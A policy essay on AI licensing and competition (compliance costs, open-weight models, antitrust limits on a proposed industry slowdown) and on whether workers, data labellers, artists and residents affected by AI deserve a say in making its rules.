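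Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", and were spreading fear of human extinction to get laws that would damage it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He wrote that if they succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI".

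None of the three softened much over the next two years. Howard argued in 2024, during the fight over California's SB 1047, that the law should regulate how people deploy models but not their release. Ng was disappointed in July 2025 when Congress dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That November, LeCun told a senator alarmed by a report of AI-run hacking that people were using such studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". LeCun and Ng had commercial interests too, since LeCun's employer gave away its models and Ng invests in AI start-ups.

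By 2026 conservative commentators were making much the same argument. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compared safety rules that shut out rivals to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market. In The Alpena News, Erickson predicted that Anthropic would pass an approval process based on model size but start-ups would not.

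### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that compliance costs $10 million a year for staff, outside evaluators and paperwork. A company that spends $10 billion a year would hardly notice, because that is 0.1% of its spending. For a company that spends $50 million a year, it is 20%, and the company might have to give up a fifth of its engineers.

Legislators can avoid this by exempting small companies. If the duty begins at $500 million of annual spending, the second company pays nothing. But raising annual spending from $499 million to $501 million would then cost a company $12 million, of which $10 million would buy no computing power or research.

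A gradual charge would remove the sudden jump in cost at the threshold. For example, the government could pay for the evaluations and charge each company 2% of its spending above $500 million, with a maximum charge of $10 million.

| Annual spending | No exemption | Exemption below $500 million | Gradual charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $10 million (20%) | Nothing | Nothing |
| $499 million | $10 million (2%) | Nothing | Nothing |
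| $501 million | $10 million (2%) | $10 million (2%) | $20,000 (0.004%) |
| $10 billion | $10 million (0.1%) | $10 million (0.1%) | $10 million (0.1%) |

Companies respond to thresholds like this. In France, where many labour duties begin at 50 employees, economists have found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. An AI developer would probably not stop growing to save $10 million if it expected to earn billions, but it might well delay, or split a project between two companies.

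The main proposals already contain exemptions. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, in The Next Web, concluded that Anthropic's June framework would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. According to Lawfare, a law and national security publication, Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should exempt smaller companies not working at the frontier. Erickson's prediction therefore seems wrong for most start-ups, which wouldn't need to apply for a licence. It could still come true for a start-up that grew large enough to threaten Anthropic, which should be competition policy's main concern.

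### Open-weight developers

An exemption for small companies doesn't help a large developer that publishes its models' parameters. Suppose it trains a model above the threshold, and the licence requires it to test the model, protect it from theft before release, and report what it found. It can do all of that as well as any other developer. But if the licence also requires it to monitor users for misuse and shut the model down when the regulator says so, it can't comply once strangers have copied the model onto their own computers.

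Careful drafting can solve part of this problem. The final text of SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so publishing a model did not automatically break that rule. But if the regulator is worried that a model could help someone make a pathogen, this exemption leaves the danger in place. Somebody would probably remove the published model's safeguards, so the regulator would have to judge the model before release as if it had none.

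That is a stricter test than closed models face, and it burdens companies that release open ones. Erickson thinks it would hurt Meta most, and estimates that Meta's open models are about four months behind the best closed models. The Washington Examiner article likewise treats Amodei's call for a power to block models that fail safety tests as effectively a restriction on open-source rivals.

The stricter test for open-weight models is still justified if the danger is real, but it would be hard to defend for a model that added little to what people could already download. A regulator could reduce the unfairness by comparing each open-weight model with those already available, including foreign ones, and refusing only models that would make a serious attack noticeably easier. If Americans could download an equally capable Chinese model, refusing an American one would protect only the developer's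 competitors with closed models.

### Airlines, privacy law and generic drugs

Axios reported that Amodei has compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which all go through rigorous testing. Critics of licensing also draw on aviation. Erickson uses Stigler's example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which let no new major airline start. Until 1978 an airline needed the board's permission to fly between American states, and a Senate investigation in the 1970s counted 79 applications between 1950 and 1974.

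Passengers paid more under the Civil Aeronautics Board's rules. The board had no authority over flights within a single state, so a California airline could set its own fares. In the mid-1970s it charged about $19 to fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco. A flight from Boston to Washington, about 60 miles longer, cost about $42 under the board's rules. California had better weather and fuller planes, but these differences were hardly enough to explain a fare less than half as high.

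The board refused these airlines on economic grounds, not because their planes were unsafe. An applicant had to show that the "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and existing airlines could argue that the market had enough competitors. A separate agency certified that airlines were safe to fly. Congress phased out the economic permission after 1978 but kept the safety certificate, and many new airlines started. The airline record is therefore strong evidence against letting officials decide whether a market needs another company, but weak evidence against safety licences.

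An AI law could bring back the economic test by accident. Under the July FRONTIER Act, evaluators consider whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose two companies build equally capable and risky models a month apart. The first model brings a large benefit because nobody had one like it before. An evaluator might decide that the second adds very little because customers can already buy the first, and therefore judge the same risk unacceptable. Adding a sentence that requires evaluators to ignore competing products would fix this.

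The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer parallel to the fixed-cost argument because it applies to companies of almost every size. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites before and after enforcement began in May 2018. A week after it began, the websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms. They were more likely to drop small suppliers. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

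The effect on mobile apps was larger. Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that left had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular.

An AI licence with a high threshold would spare most companies the direct costs that the GDPR imposed, but not necessarily the indirect effect. The websites dropped small suppliers partly because a large one seemed safer. If Congress licensed the five largest AI developers, a hospital might refuse to buy from a sixth that was too small to need a licence. A start-up should therefore be able to apply voluntarily, at a price it can afford.

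Generic drugs show how an approval rule can widen a market. Before 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy of a newer brand-name drug in the United States often had to repeat expensive safety and effectiveness trials. The Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984 let it show instead that its copy contained the same active ingredient and that the body absorbed it in the same way. Generics rose from 19% of American prescriptions that year to around 90% in recent years. Pharmacists could substitute an unfamiliar company's pill because the Food and Drug Administration had found it equivalent. State substitution laws and insurers' pressure to save money also helped, so trust in the approval explains only part of the rise.

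The Washington Examiner's analogy therefore supports both sides of the argument, because cheap approval helped generic companies as much as costly approval had held them back. An AI regulator could copy the method for companies that adapt a licensed model, much as ControlAI would give most of them an automatic licence. It could not do so for a model trained from scratch, because no test shows that two models are equivalent, as tests can for two pills.

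### Training costs

Supporters of licensing reply that hardly anyone can afford to compete at the frontier anyway. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. A $10 million licence would add 1% to the cost of a training run of that size. Erickson himself notes that Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025. The cost of an audit will not deter investors willing to finance such losses.

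This reply is good where the threshold is high, but it gets weaker as the threshold falls. Suppose a chip capable of 10^15 operations a second achieves 40% of that in practice, or about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10^26 FLOPs then costs about $140 million, and one of 10^25 FLOPs about $14 million. For a company that made one 10^25 run a year, the hypothetical $10 million duty would add about 70% to the cost of computing. The EU uses the lower threshold without a minimum revenue, although its duties may cost much less than $10 million. Cheaper chips will bring more companies over any fixed compute threshold, which is a good reason to add a test of revenue or spending, as Anthropic's plan does.

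The bigger danger at the frontier is delay. If a regulator held a challenger's only model for 60 days, a company spending $1 billion a year would spend about $164 million while earning nothing from that model. An incumbent under the same rule could keep selling its previous models, as OpenAI could during its 12-day wait in June 2026. It could also reassure investors more easily because it has been through the process before.

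Training costs are therefore a better answer to the complaint about compliance costs than to the complaint about official discretion. A licence with a high threshold, published tests and a firm deadline would probably have little effect on who can compete at the frontier, but one with vague tests and no deadline could keep out the rare challenger that had raised the money.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

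Safety measures other than a licence could also protect the leading companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI improves. He wanted to give safety research time to catch up, and admitted that some of this coordination was "legally challenging".

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly looks a lot like such an agreement. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption.

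Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that a coordinated slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) notes that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and does not allege that the safety fears are fake. The complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

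The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement about speed. Executives who praise each other's ideas in public may not have agreed to anything definite, and companies can work together on test methods without slowing down. If the plaintiffs do prove an agreement, good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court held that Congress, but not the competitors themselves, could decide that competition was too dangerous in an industry.

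Companies have more freedom to cooperate on safety if they don't also agree on how fast to develop AI. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law offers several ways to cooperate, with different degrees of protection from antitrust liability. Companies can describe a project to the Justice Department in advance and ask whether it would sue. They can also register some joint research and standards work, which limits any damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were already sharing information through an industry group to catch rivals copying their models.

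But legal uncertainty may discourage useful cooperation. Lawfare argues that cooperation could reduce catastrophic risks, while companies fear that it will bring an investigation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the antitrust agencies in May for a clear safe harbour for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Companies had some reason for caution, because the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief had said in April that his staff discussed improper collaboration between AI companies "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

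Even cooperation that makes software safer can disadvantage the companies left out of it. ProMarket raised this concern about Project Glasswing, in which 40 large companies got early access to a powerful Anthropic model and shared what they learned about security. Google could repair its systems before a smaller competitor had seen the model. Letting any company with important software apply to join would keep most of the benefit and reduce the unfairness.

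The Trump administration disliked the request for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption, but the waiver in Amodei's essay is narrow. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Another American official wanted to hear more before judging any safety collaboration, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

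Ferguson's charge fits a licence better than a voluntary slowdown. If only the four leaders slow down, their customers lose out but their challengers catch up, so the leaders would want a rule that binds everyone. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a reasonable aim, and also one a critic would expect an incumbent to have.

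In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law would mostly remove the antitrust problem, since companies may lobby for one and must obey it once it passes. Its effect on competition would depend on how Congress measured speed. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a capability test and a challenger's scores 60. If each may improve by 10% a year, they could reach 110 and 66 after one year, widening the gap from 40 points to 44. If the limit were instead a score of 110 for everyone, the challenger could catch up.

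## Who counts as affected, and what claim do they have to a say?

Fair competition between AI companies would not give their data workers or the people living beside their data centres any part in making the rules. The Stochastic Parrots statement of March 2023 named several groups as deserving a say. Workers, artists and residents have since formed unions, sued companies and lobbied Congress, so their complaints are now easier to examine.

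### Five groups and their complaints

In July 2026 Montefiore Medical Center, a hospital in the Bronx, laid off 12 nurses whose job was to read patients' charts and persuade insurers to pay for the care doctors had ordered. Their union, NYSNA, said in a press release, *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), that the hospital planned to replace them with AI software from Datavant. Montefiore described the software as a nonclinical aid to paperwork and called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading" (TechSpot, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, 2026). The union says the layoffs violate a contract with safeguards against AI, which nurses in the city won after a 41-day strike that began in January.

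Nobody knows how many jobs AI has eliminated. Employers cited AI for 142,393 American job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 21% of the total, compared with 54,694 in the same period of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). But a company may prefer blaming AI to admitting that sales are poor, and The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) found the evidence patchy. The count also misses jobs that employers quietly decided not to fill.

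Data labellers sort, rate and write the examples that developers use to train models. Some read violent or sexual material so that a filter can learn to block it. In January 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers had done this for OpenAI, through a contractor called Sama, for less than $2 an hour. Mathenge's *Data Workers Organizing* traces the African Content Moderators Union, formed that year, to conditions at Sama. Koebler (2026) found in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyans were still doing underpaid work on AI training and moderation, and were organising through a Data Labelers Association. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative.

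Automated systems also evaluate people who have never worked for an AI company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination, which the company denies. A federal judge let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age-discrimination claim. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that suing the software company doesn't free the employer from responsibility.

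Artists complain that developers took their work. Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI and other makers of image generators in January 2023 for training on their pictures without permission, and a judge let their main copyright claims go ahead in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle book authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated copies.

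Elon Musk's company xAI powered a data centre in Memphis with gas turbines, near neighbourhoods that already had polluted air. It ran the turbines at first without air permits, saying they were temporary and didn't need permits. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue. The county health department approved 15 turbines the following month.

### Which of these harms would a licence reach?

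A regulator that tested only for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would have no reason to look at any of these complaints. The labellers, the artists and the Memphis residents object to how developers build models. A frontier developer chooses its contractors, training data and power supply, so Congress could make a licence depend on those choices. The nurses and Mobley object to how a hospital or an employer used software, so they need rules for hospitals and employers. A frontier licence might miss that software even if the licence covered every kind of harm, because the software may not contain a frontier model.

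There is a good case for keeping the licence narrow. A court can order an employer to compensate someone it wrongly rejected, but nobody can compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. Other officials already enforce labour, discrimination, copyright and clean-air laws. An evaluator can test whether a model finds security holes, but can't determine before release how many nurses hospitals will dismiss because of it. A regulator able to refuse a licence on any social ground would have enormous power over companies, which a president could use to punish one of them.

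But this case assumes that other laws will cover what the licence leaves out. Congress could undermine it by passing a narrow safety law that also stops states from making wider ones. In the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), unions, civil rights groups and others criticised President Trump's attempt to block state AI laws by executive order, and asked for a federal law that would be "a floor, not a ceiling". A narrow licence would not harm the nurses if state legislatures remained free to protect workers, but if it overrode those protections, the nurses would be worse off than with no licence.

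### Should being affected give people a say?

The main argument for including these groups is what political philosophers call the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian. The political scientist Robert Dahl revived it in 1970, though he saw that it might have absurd results. A friend of his in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because those elections affected his country so much.

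The principle is attractive because it gives people some control over their lives. Warren (2017) argues in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that having a say lets people decide their future together and reduce the risks they face, and that without one they are largely at the mercy of others.

But it is hard to say whom a decision affects. Suppose a regulator can afford to develop only one new test for AI models, either for whether they help people make pathogens or for whether they are biased in hiring. If it chooses the pathogen test, a job applicant's situation doesn't change, so in a strictly causal sense the decision didn't affect her, yet she had a stake in it. Robert Goodin used similar reasoning in 2007 to argue that the principle must include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. That brings in still more people, because the regulator could also have spent the money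 on something else entirely. Goodin concluded that, ideally, almost everyone on earth would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it was made.

Goodin accepted that giving the whole world a vote was impractical and suggested approximating it. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, replies that the principle then loses its purpose, which was to determine who gets a say. It also gives us no way to tell which approximation is best. If the whole world can't vote on an AI licence, it doesn't follow that the vote should go to Americans rather than to the residents of Memphis.

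The philosopher David Miller makes a more damaging objection in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (2020). Job candidates have a lot at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They are entitled to a committee that considers them fairly. Miller argues that, in general, people affected by a decision can demand that the decision-makers give their interests due consideration. He argues that they should sometimes also be able to put their case directly, but should help to decide in only a few cases.

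Miller's objection also applies to AI companies. A developer applying for a licence is like the job candidate, so it deserves a fair hearing but not a seat on the body that decides. Anyone who would keep data labellers off a standards board because they have an interest in the outcome should want to keep developers off it too.

Some of the labellers do not now get even due consideration. If the AI regulator says working conditions are outside its remit, and the labour inspectorate has no power over a foreign developer, nobody is considering the labellers' interests. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a tripwire. When a decision badly affects people who cannot influence it, that is a reason to investigate, though the remedy may be better labour law rather than a vote.

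Miller thinks a person has a stronger claim to take part when a government makes binding rules for her and can force her to obey. Philosophers call this the *all-subjected principle*. It would give Americans a say over American law, but it would give most Kenyan labellers no say. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin argues that this principle also reaches well beyond borders, because states now punish foreigners abroad for crimes such as planning terrorism. Miller answers that a law matters in this sense only if it shapes someone's life, and few people's lives are shaped by a foreign law they will never break.

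The labellers and artists have another argument, which doesn't depend on being affected. Fung and Gray summarise a chapter by Laura Valentini, who lived in Britain during the Brexit referendum but could not vote in it. She thinks she deserved some influence because she had contributed to the cooperative arrangements that keep the country going. Labellers and artists similarly contributed to the models, and *The Right to AI* (2025) lists the production of data among its grounds for giving communities a part in governing AI. Their contribution gives them a claim that most people whom AI affects don't have. The claim is clearest for decisions about pay, consent and credit, and much weaker for decisions about pathogens.

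### What affected people know

Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12 nurses, had worked at Montefiore for 39 years. She asked the hospital to keep a licensed nurse on the final review and to meet with the people who do the work. The nurses fear that the software will drop complicated cases and that a patient will never get approval for surgery as a result.

Suppose the department handles 190 routine cases and 10 complicated ones (these figures are invented). The nurses get 152 routine cases and seven complicated ones approved, 159 in all. The software gets 160 routine cases approved but only one complicated one, 161 in all. A manager who compared the totals would think the software slightly better, even though six more very sick patients had lost their cover. The nurses would know to count the complicated cases separately.

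Officials already take advice on AI from people with a stake in the outcome. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of public consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia, notes that governments tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed or invested in AI. The nurses have a stake too, because they want to keep their jobs, and they may be wrong about Datavant's software, but officials can ask them for evidence as easily as they can ask engineers.

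The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, makes a much broader claim. Its president, Liz Shuler, said that nobody understands how to build the future of work better than the labour movement, according to The Stand (2025). In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the federation calls for worker input from research and development onwards. Input that early makes sense for a hospital tool, because a nurse can spot a bad assumption before anyone builds on it. It is harder to see what a union could add to the early training of a general-purpose model that is not designed for any particular workplace.

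Nurses and illustrators also have no special knowledge of whether a model could help someone make a virus. Data labellers might know something useful, because some safety filters are trained on their labels. If a contractor allows 20 seconds to judge each passage, the labellers will know that many of the labels are guesses, and the developer's published safety framework may not mention this. That is a good reason for an evaluator to interview labellers, but the evaluator could do so thoroughly without giving them any part in the decision.

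### Would people trust rules made without them?

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, separates how well a system works from whether people accept its authority. Social media gave billions of people new ways to speak and organise, but the public still asked why a handful of companies should set the rules. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions to remove posts and publishes reasons. Abiri thinks such bodies can make decisions less arbitrary but can't explain why Meta should have so much power.

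The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building could face the same objection, even if its tests are excellent. Abiri would put important rules in institutions that the public already recognises, explain them in terms people can follow, and let people challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer. Nguyen and colleagues warned similarly about a regulator that ignored the public's own concerns.

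People often trust rules they had no part in making. Airline passengers don't help certify aircraft, and most fly without worrying about this. It helps that an elected government set up the regulator and that investigators publish their findings after crashes. A public AI regulator with the same features might earn trust even with no artists or nurses on its board. Trust is also a poor guide to whether rules are good, since a clever publicity campaign might win more of it than an honest consultation.

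Polls leave little doubt that Americans want stricter rules. Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. As Austin describes it, the second result combines two policies, and someone might want to stop a nearby data centre without wanting to stop AI development. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% said they would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That result is more impressive because the question mentioned a drawback, although people might answer differently if they were told how long the delay would be. Polling cited in the Economic Policy Institute letter found that 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans supported new regulations to protect society.

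The evidence on who should make the rules is thinner and mixed. Liz Shuler concluded from the AFL-CIO's own poll, released in 2026, that workers trust the labour movement on AI more than either party, their employers or the technology companies. *Lost in Translation* reports polling in which people preferred to have developers regulate AI. Neither result shows whether the public wants data labellers or people living near data centres to have a say. A better poll would have people choose between elected officials, scientists, companies and affected groups, and would tell them how much time each option might add.

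### If everyone is in danger, who has a special claim?

An engineered pandemic could kill a data labeller, the executive who hired her and the senator who voted on the licence. Their stakes are about equal, so the all-affected principle gives each of them an equal claim to a say. It also gives a claim to people in countries with no AI companies, because the pandemic could kill them too.

Most decisions about AI don't affect everybody equally. Fung and Gray use climate change, which affects everyone, as a comparison. In the same volume, Melissa Lane argues that those who suffer most from climate change have a right to greater consideration and influence. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) turn this idea into a rule that each person's vote should count in proportion to how much the decision affects her.

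In an example adapted from theirs, a content moderator wants developers to pay for counselling, an illustrator wants them to ask before using her pictures, and a Memphis resident wants a limit on gas turbines. Each proposal matters enormously to the person who wants it and would slightly raise the price of an AI service that the other two use. With equal votes, all three proposals lose by two to one. If each person's vote counts five times on her own proposal and once on the others, each proposal passes by five to two, and all three people are better off.

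If a developer could vote too, it would have to pay for all three proposals and might argue that its vote should count for six each time. Each proposal would then lose by eight to five. Angell and Huseby reply that having a large sum of money at stake doesn't necessarily mean having a strong interest, and that control over one's life matters more to people who have little of it. That seems right, but whoever sets the weights will still largely decide the result. Their rule is therefore more useful for deciding whom a regulator must hear than for counting votes.

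On this view, which groups have a special claim depends on the decision. Labellers have the same claim as everyone else when a government decides how much risk of catastrophe to accept, but they should be among the first people it hears from when it decides what developers owe their contractors.

### Don't legislatures already represent them?

Elected legislatures have a strong claim to speak for the public, because every citizen has one vote and can help to remove them. Some members of Congress have taken up these complaints. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, urged the Trump administration to build the AFL-CIO's principles into federal AI policy and purchasing, according to Kelly's office (*Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*). Their support shows that the labour federation has at least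 some voice in Congress.

Representation didn't save the nurses' jobs, however. Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* reports that a city council member, three state assembly members and a state senator joined the nurses' event on 1 July. The politicians could criticise the hospital, but no law they had passed let them stop the layoffs.

Kenyan data labellers can't vote for anyone in Congress, so they have had to look for help elsewhere. In September 2026 the French union CGT and two Kenyan civil-society groups served formal notice on Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company, over workers' rights at its Kenyan subsidiary, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Since 2017 French law has required large companies to try to prevent serious abuses by their subsidiaries abroad. Congress could impose a similar duty on AI developers, which would let Kenyan workers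 use American law.

Legislatures also leave the details to agencies. A voter who cares about AI, abortion and taxes has one vote for all three, and she can't use it to tell an agency how to define an incident or which groups an evaluator must interview. The best answer to people who want to rely on Congress is for Congress to decide what the licence covers and require the agency to hear affected people when it sets the details.

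### Do advocates speak for the people they name?

Lagerspetz argues that people take part through a representative only if they can authorise that representative. The nurses' union meets this condition fairly easily. It has about 45,000 members and was speaking for 12 of them, who were there to speak for themselves.

It is hard to say whom the AFL-CIO speaks for when it talks about "workers", since only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. The AFL-CIO says it developed its principles with input from workers and unions across industries, which is better than writing them alone but doesn't show what non-members think. The signatories of the May 2026 letter to Congress range from large unions to research organisations such as Data & Society, which has no members who could vote its leaders out. A research organisation may know more about automated hiring than any union does, but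 nobody has chosen it to represent them.

Affected people also disagree with each other. Some illustrators use image generators every day, and a town near a proposed data centre may have residents who dread the noise and electricians who want the work. Regulators tend to hear from the people who object, and could correct for this by asking each group how it chose its spokesperson, how many people it consulted and what the dissenters said. They should put the same questions to a trade association that claims to speak for start-ups.

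An unelected advocate may still be the best one available. A data labeller who has signed a confidentiality agreement, or who fears losing her job, might not testify in public. A civil-society group can then pass on what she says, as long as nobody mistakes the group's policy proposals for hers.

### Present harms and catastrophes

The Stochastic Parrots researchers feared that talk of powerful future AI distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more throughout. The public can apparently worry about both, though the experiments don't show how legislators divide their time.

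Advocates have started to work together as well. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, signed the unions' letter in May 2026. Encode AI, which campaigns on AI safety, also signed. Signing one letter takes little effort, but three years earlier the two camps were publicly attacking each other's priorities.

People investigating unsafe models and people investigating working conditions have practical reasons to cooperate, because both need access to company records, protection for whistleblowers and inspectors whom the company doesn't choose. An inspector who visits a developer to check its safety filters could look at the labelling contracts on the same day. A hotline for reporting dangerous models could also take reports of discrimination and pass them to the agency that handles them. None of this would require the government to refuse a licence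 because of a discrimination complaint, so the grounds for refusal could stay narrow.

Some competition would remain, because a new office with 50 staff has to decide how many work on pathogens, and Congress has time to pass only a few AI bills. The sharpest conflict would come if companies offered to accept strict tests for catastrophic risk in return for a ban on state AI laws. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely within five years might take that deal, but an artist or a nurse who depends on state law would be worse off. None of the three frontier-safety bills before Congress in December 2026 would displace stronger state laws, so their supporters did not yet have to decide whether to accept such a trade.

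## Who has taken part in writing AI rules so far?

Critics often say that governments shut affected people out of AI policymaking, but they use this complaint for three different failures. Officials may not invite a group at all, may invite it only after making the main choices, or may invite it early but write the same rules they would have written without it. More invitations would help with the first failure but not the third.

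Governments usually publish lists of participants but seldom publish drafts, so it is much easier to find out who took part than whether they influenced the result. Most of the processes described here also produced something weaker than a licensing requirement, such as a declaration or a voluntary code. These processes are still the best evidence of whom officials choose to consult when they write rules for AI.

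### The Senate's private forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators held nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests. Before the first meeting, Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* described a guest list of mainly industry officials with a "sliver" of civil society groups. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the companies could lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them".

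The later meetings were more balanced. In *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, Miller (2023) counted 108 guests at the first six meetings, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. "Civil society" is a broad category here that includes think tanks such as the Heritage Foundation as well as unions and civil rights groups. Unions sent 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven meetings and one to each of the last two, for a total of 15 out of 165, or 9%. The meeting on national security was especially lopsided, with one union president and two civil liberties lawyers among its 21 guests. Most of the others came from technology and defence companies or had held senior posts in the military or government.

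Nearly all the guests spoke for an organisation. The head of Scale AI, a company that hires people to label training data, attended the national security meeting, but the guest lists for the last five meetings don't include any data labellers. Some unions made specific demands. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA asked for a federal right to control the use of one's own voice and likeness. A lawyer for the film studios at the same meeting wanted changes to the draft bill that would create that right.

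The senators had not written any recommendations when the forums began, so their guests could still influence them. In May 2024 the four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap for Congress. They wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, a figure they took from a commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt was one of only two people to attend more than one forum. The senators encouraged "efforts to ensure" that companies consult unions and others as they develop and deploy AI, but did not propose requiring companies to do so. On discrimination, they encouraged committees to explore how AI might affect some parts of the population differently.

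The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group that had sent someone to the forums, complained that the senators barely acknowledged "mountains of evidence" about civil rights. Tech Policy Press found that civil society's reactions were almost uniformly negative. Within a week, EPIC (2024), a privacy group, and 52 other organisations and advocates published a rival report. According to Axios (2024), they wrote that any future effort must begin by consulting civil society and give "meaningful power" to representatives of affected communities.

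This looks like attendance without much influence, though the evidence is weaker than the complaints suggest. Nobody can compare the roadmap with an earlier draft, and it might not have included the sentence about consulting unions if unions had stayed away. The roadmap was also only a list of suggestions, so even the guests who liked it had not yet gotten a law passed.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

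The British government held the first international AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, reports that the signatories included Amnesty International, Britain's Trades Union Congress and the AFL-CIO. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused on remote risks from frontier models while people were already losing jobs or loans because of algorithms. They wanted the communities most exposed to harm to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

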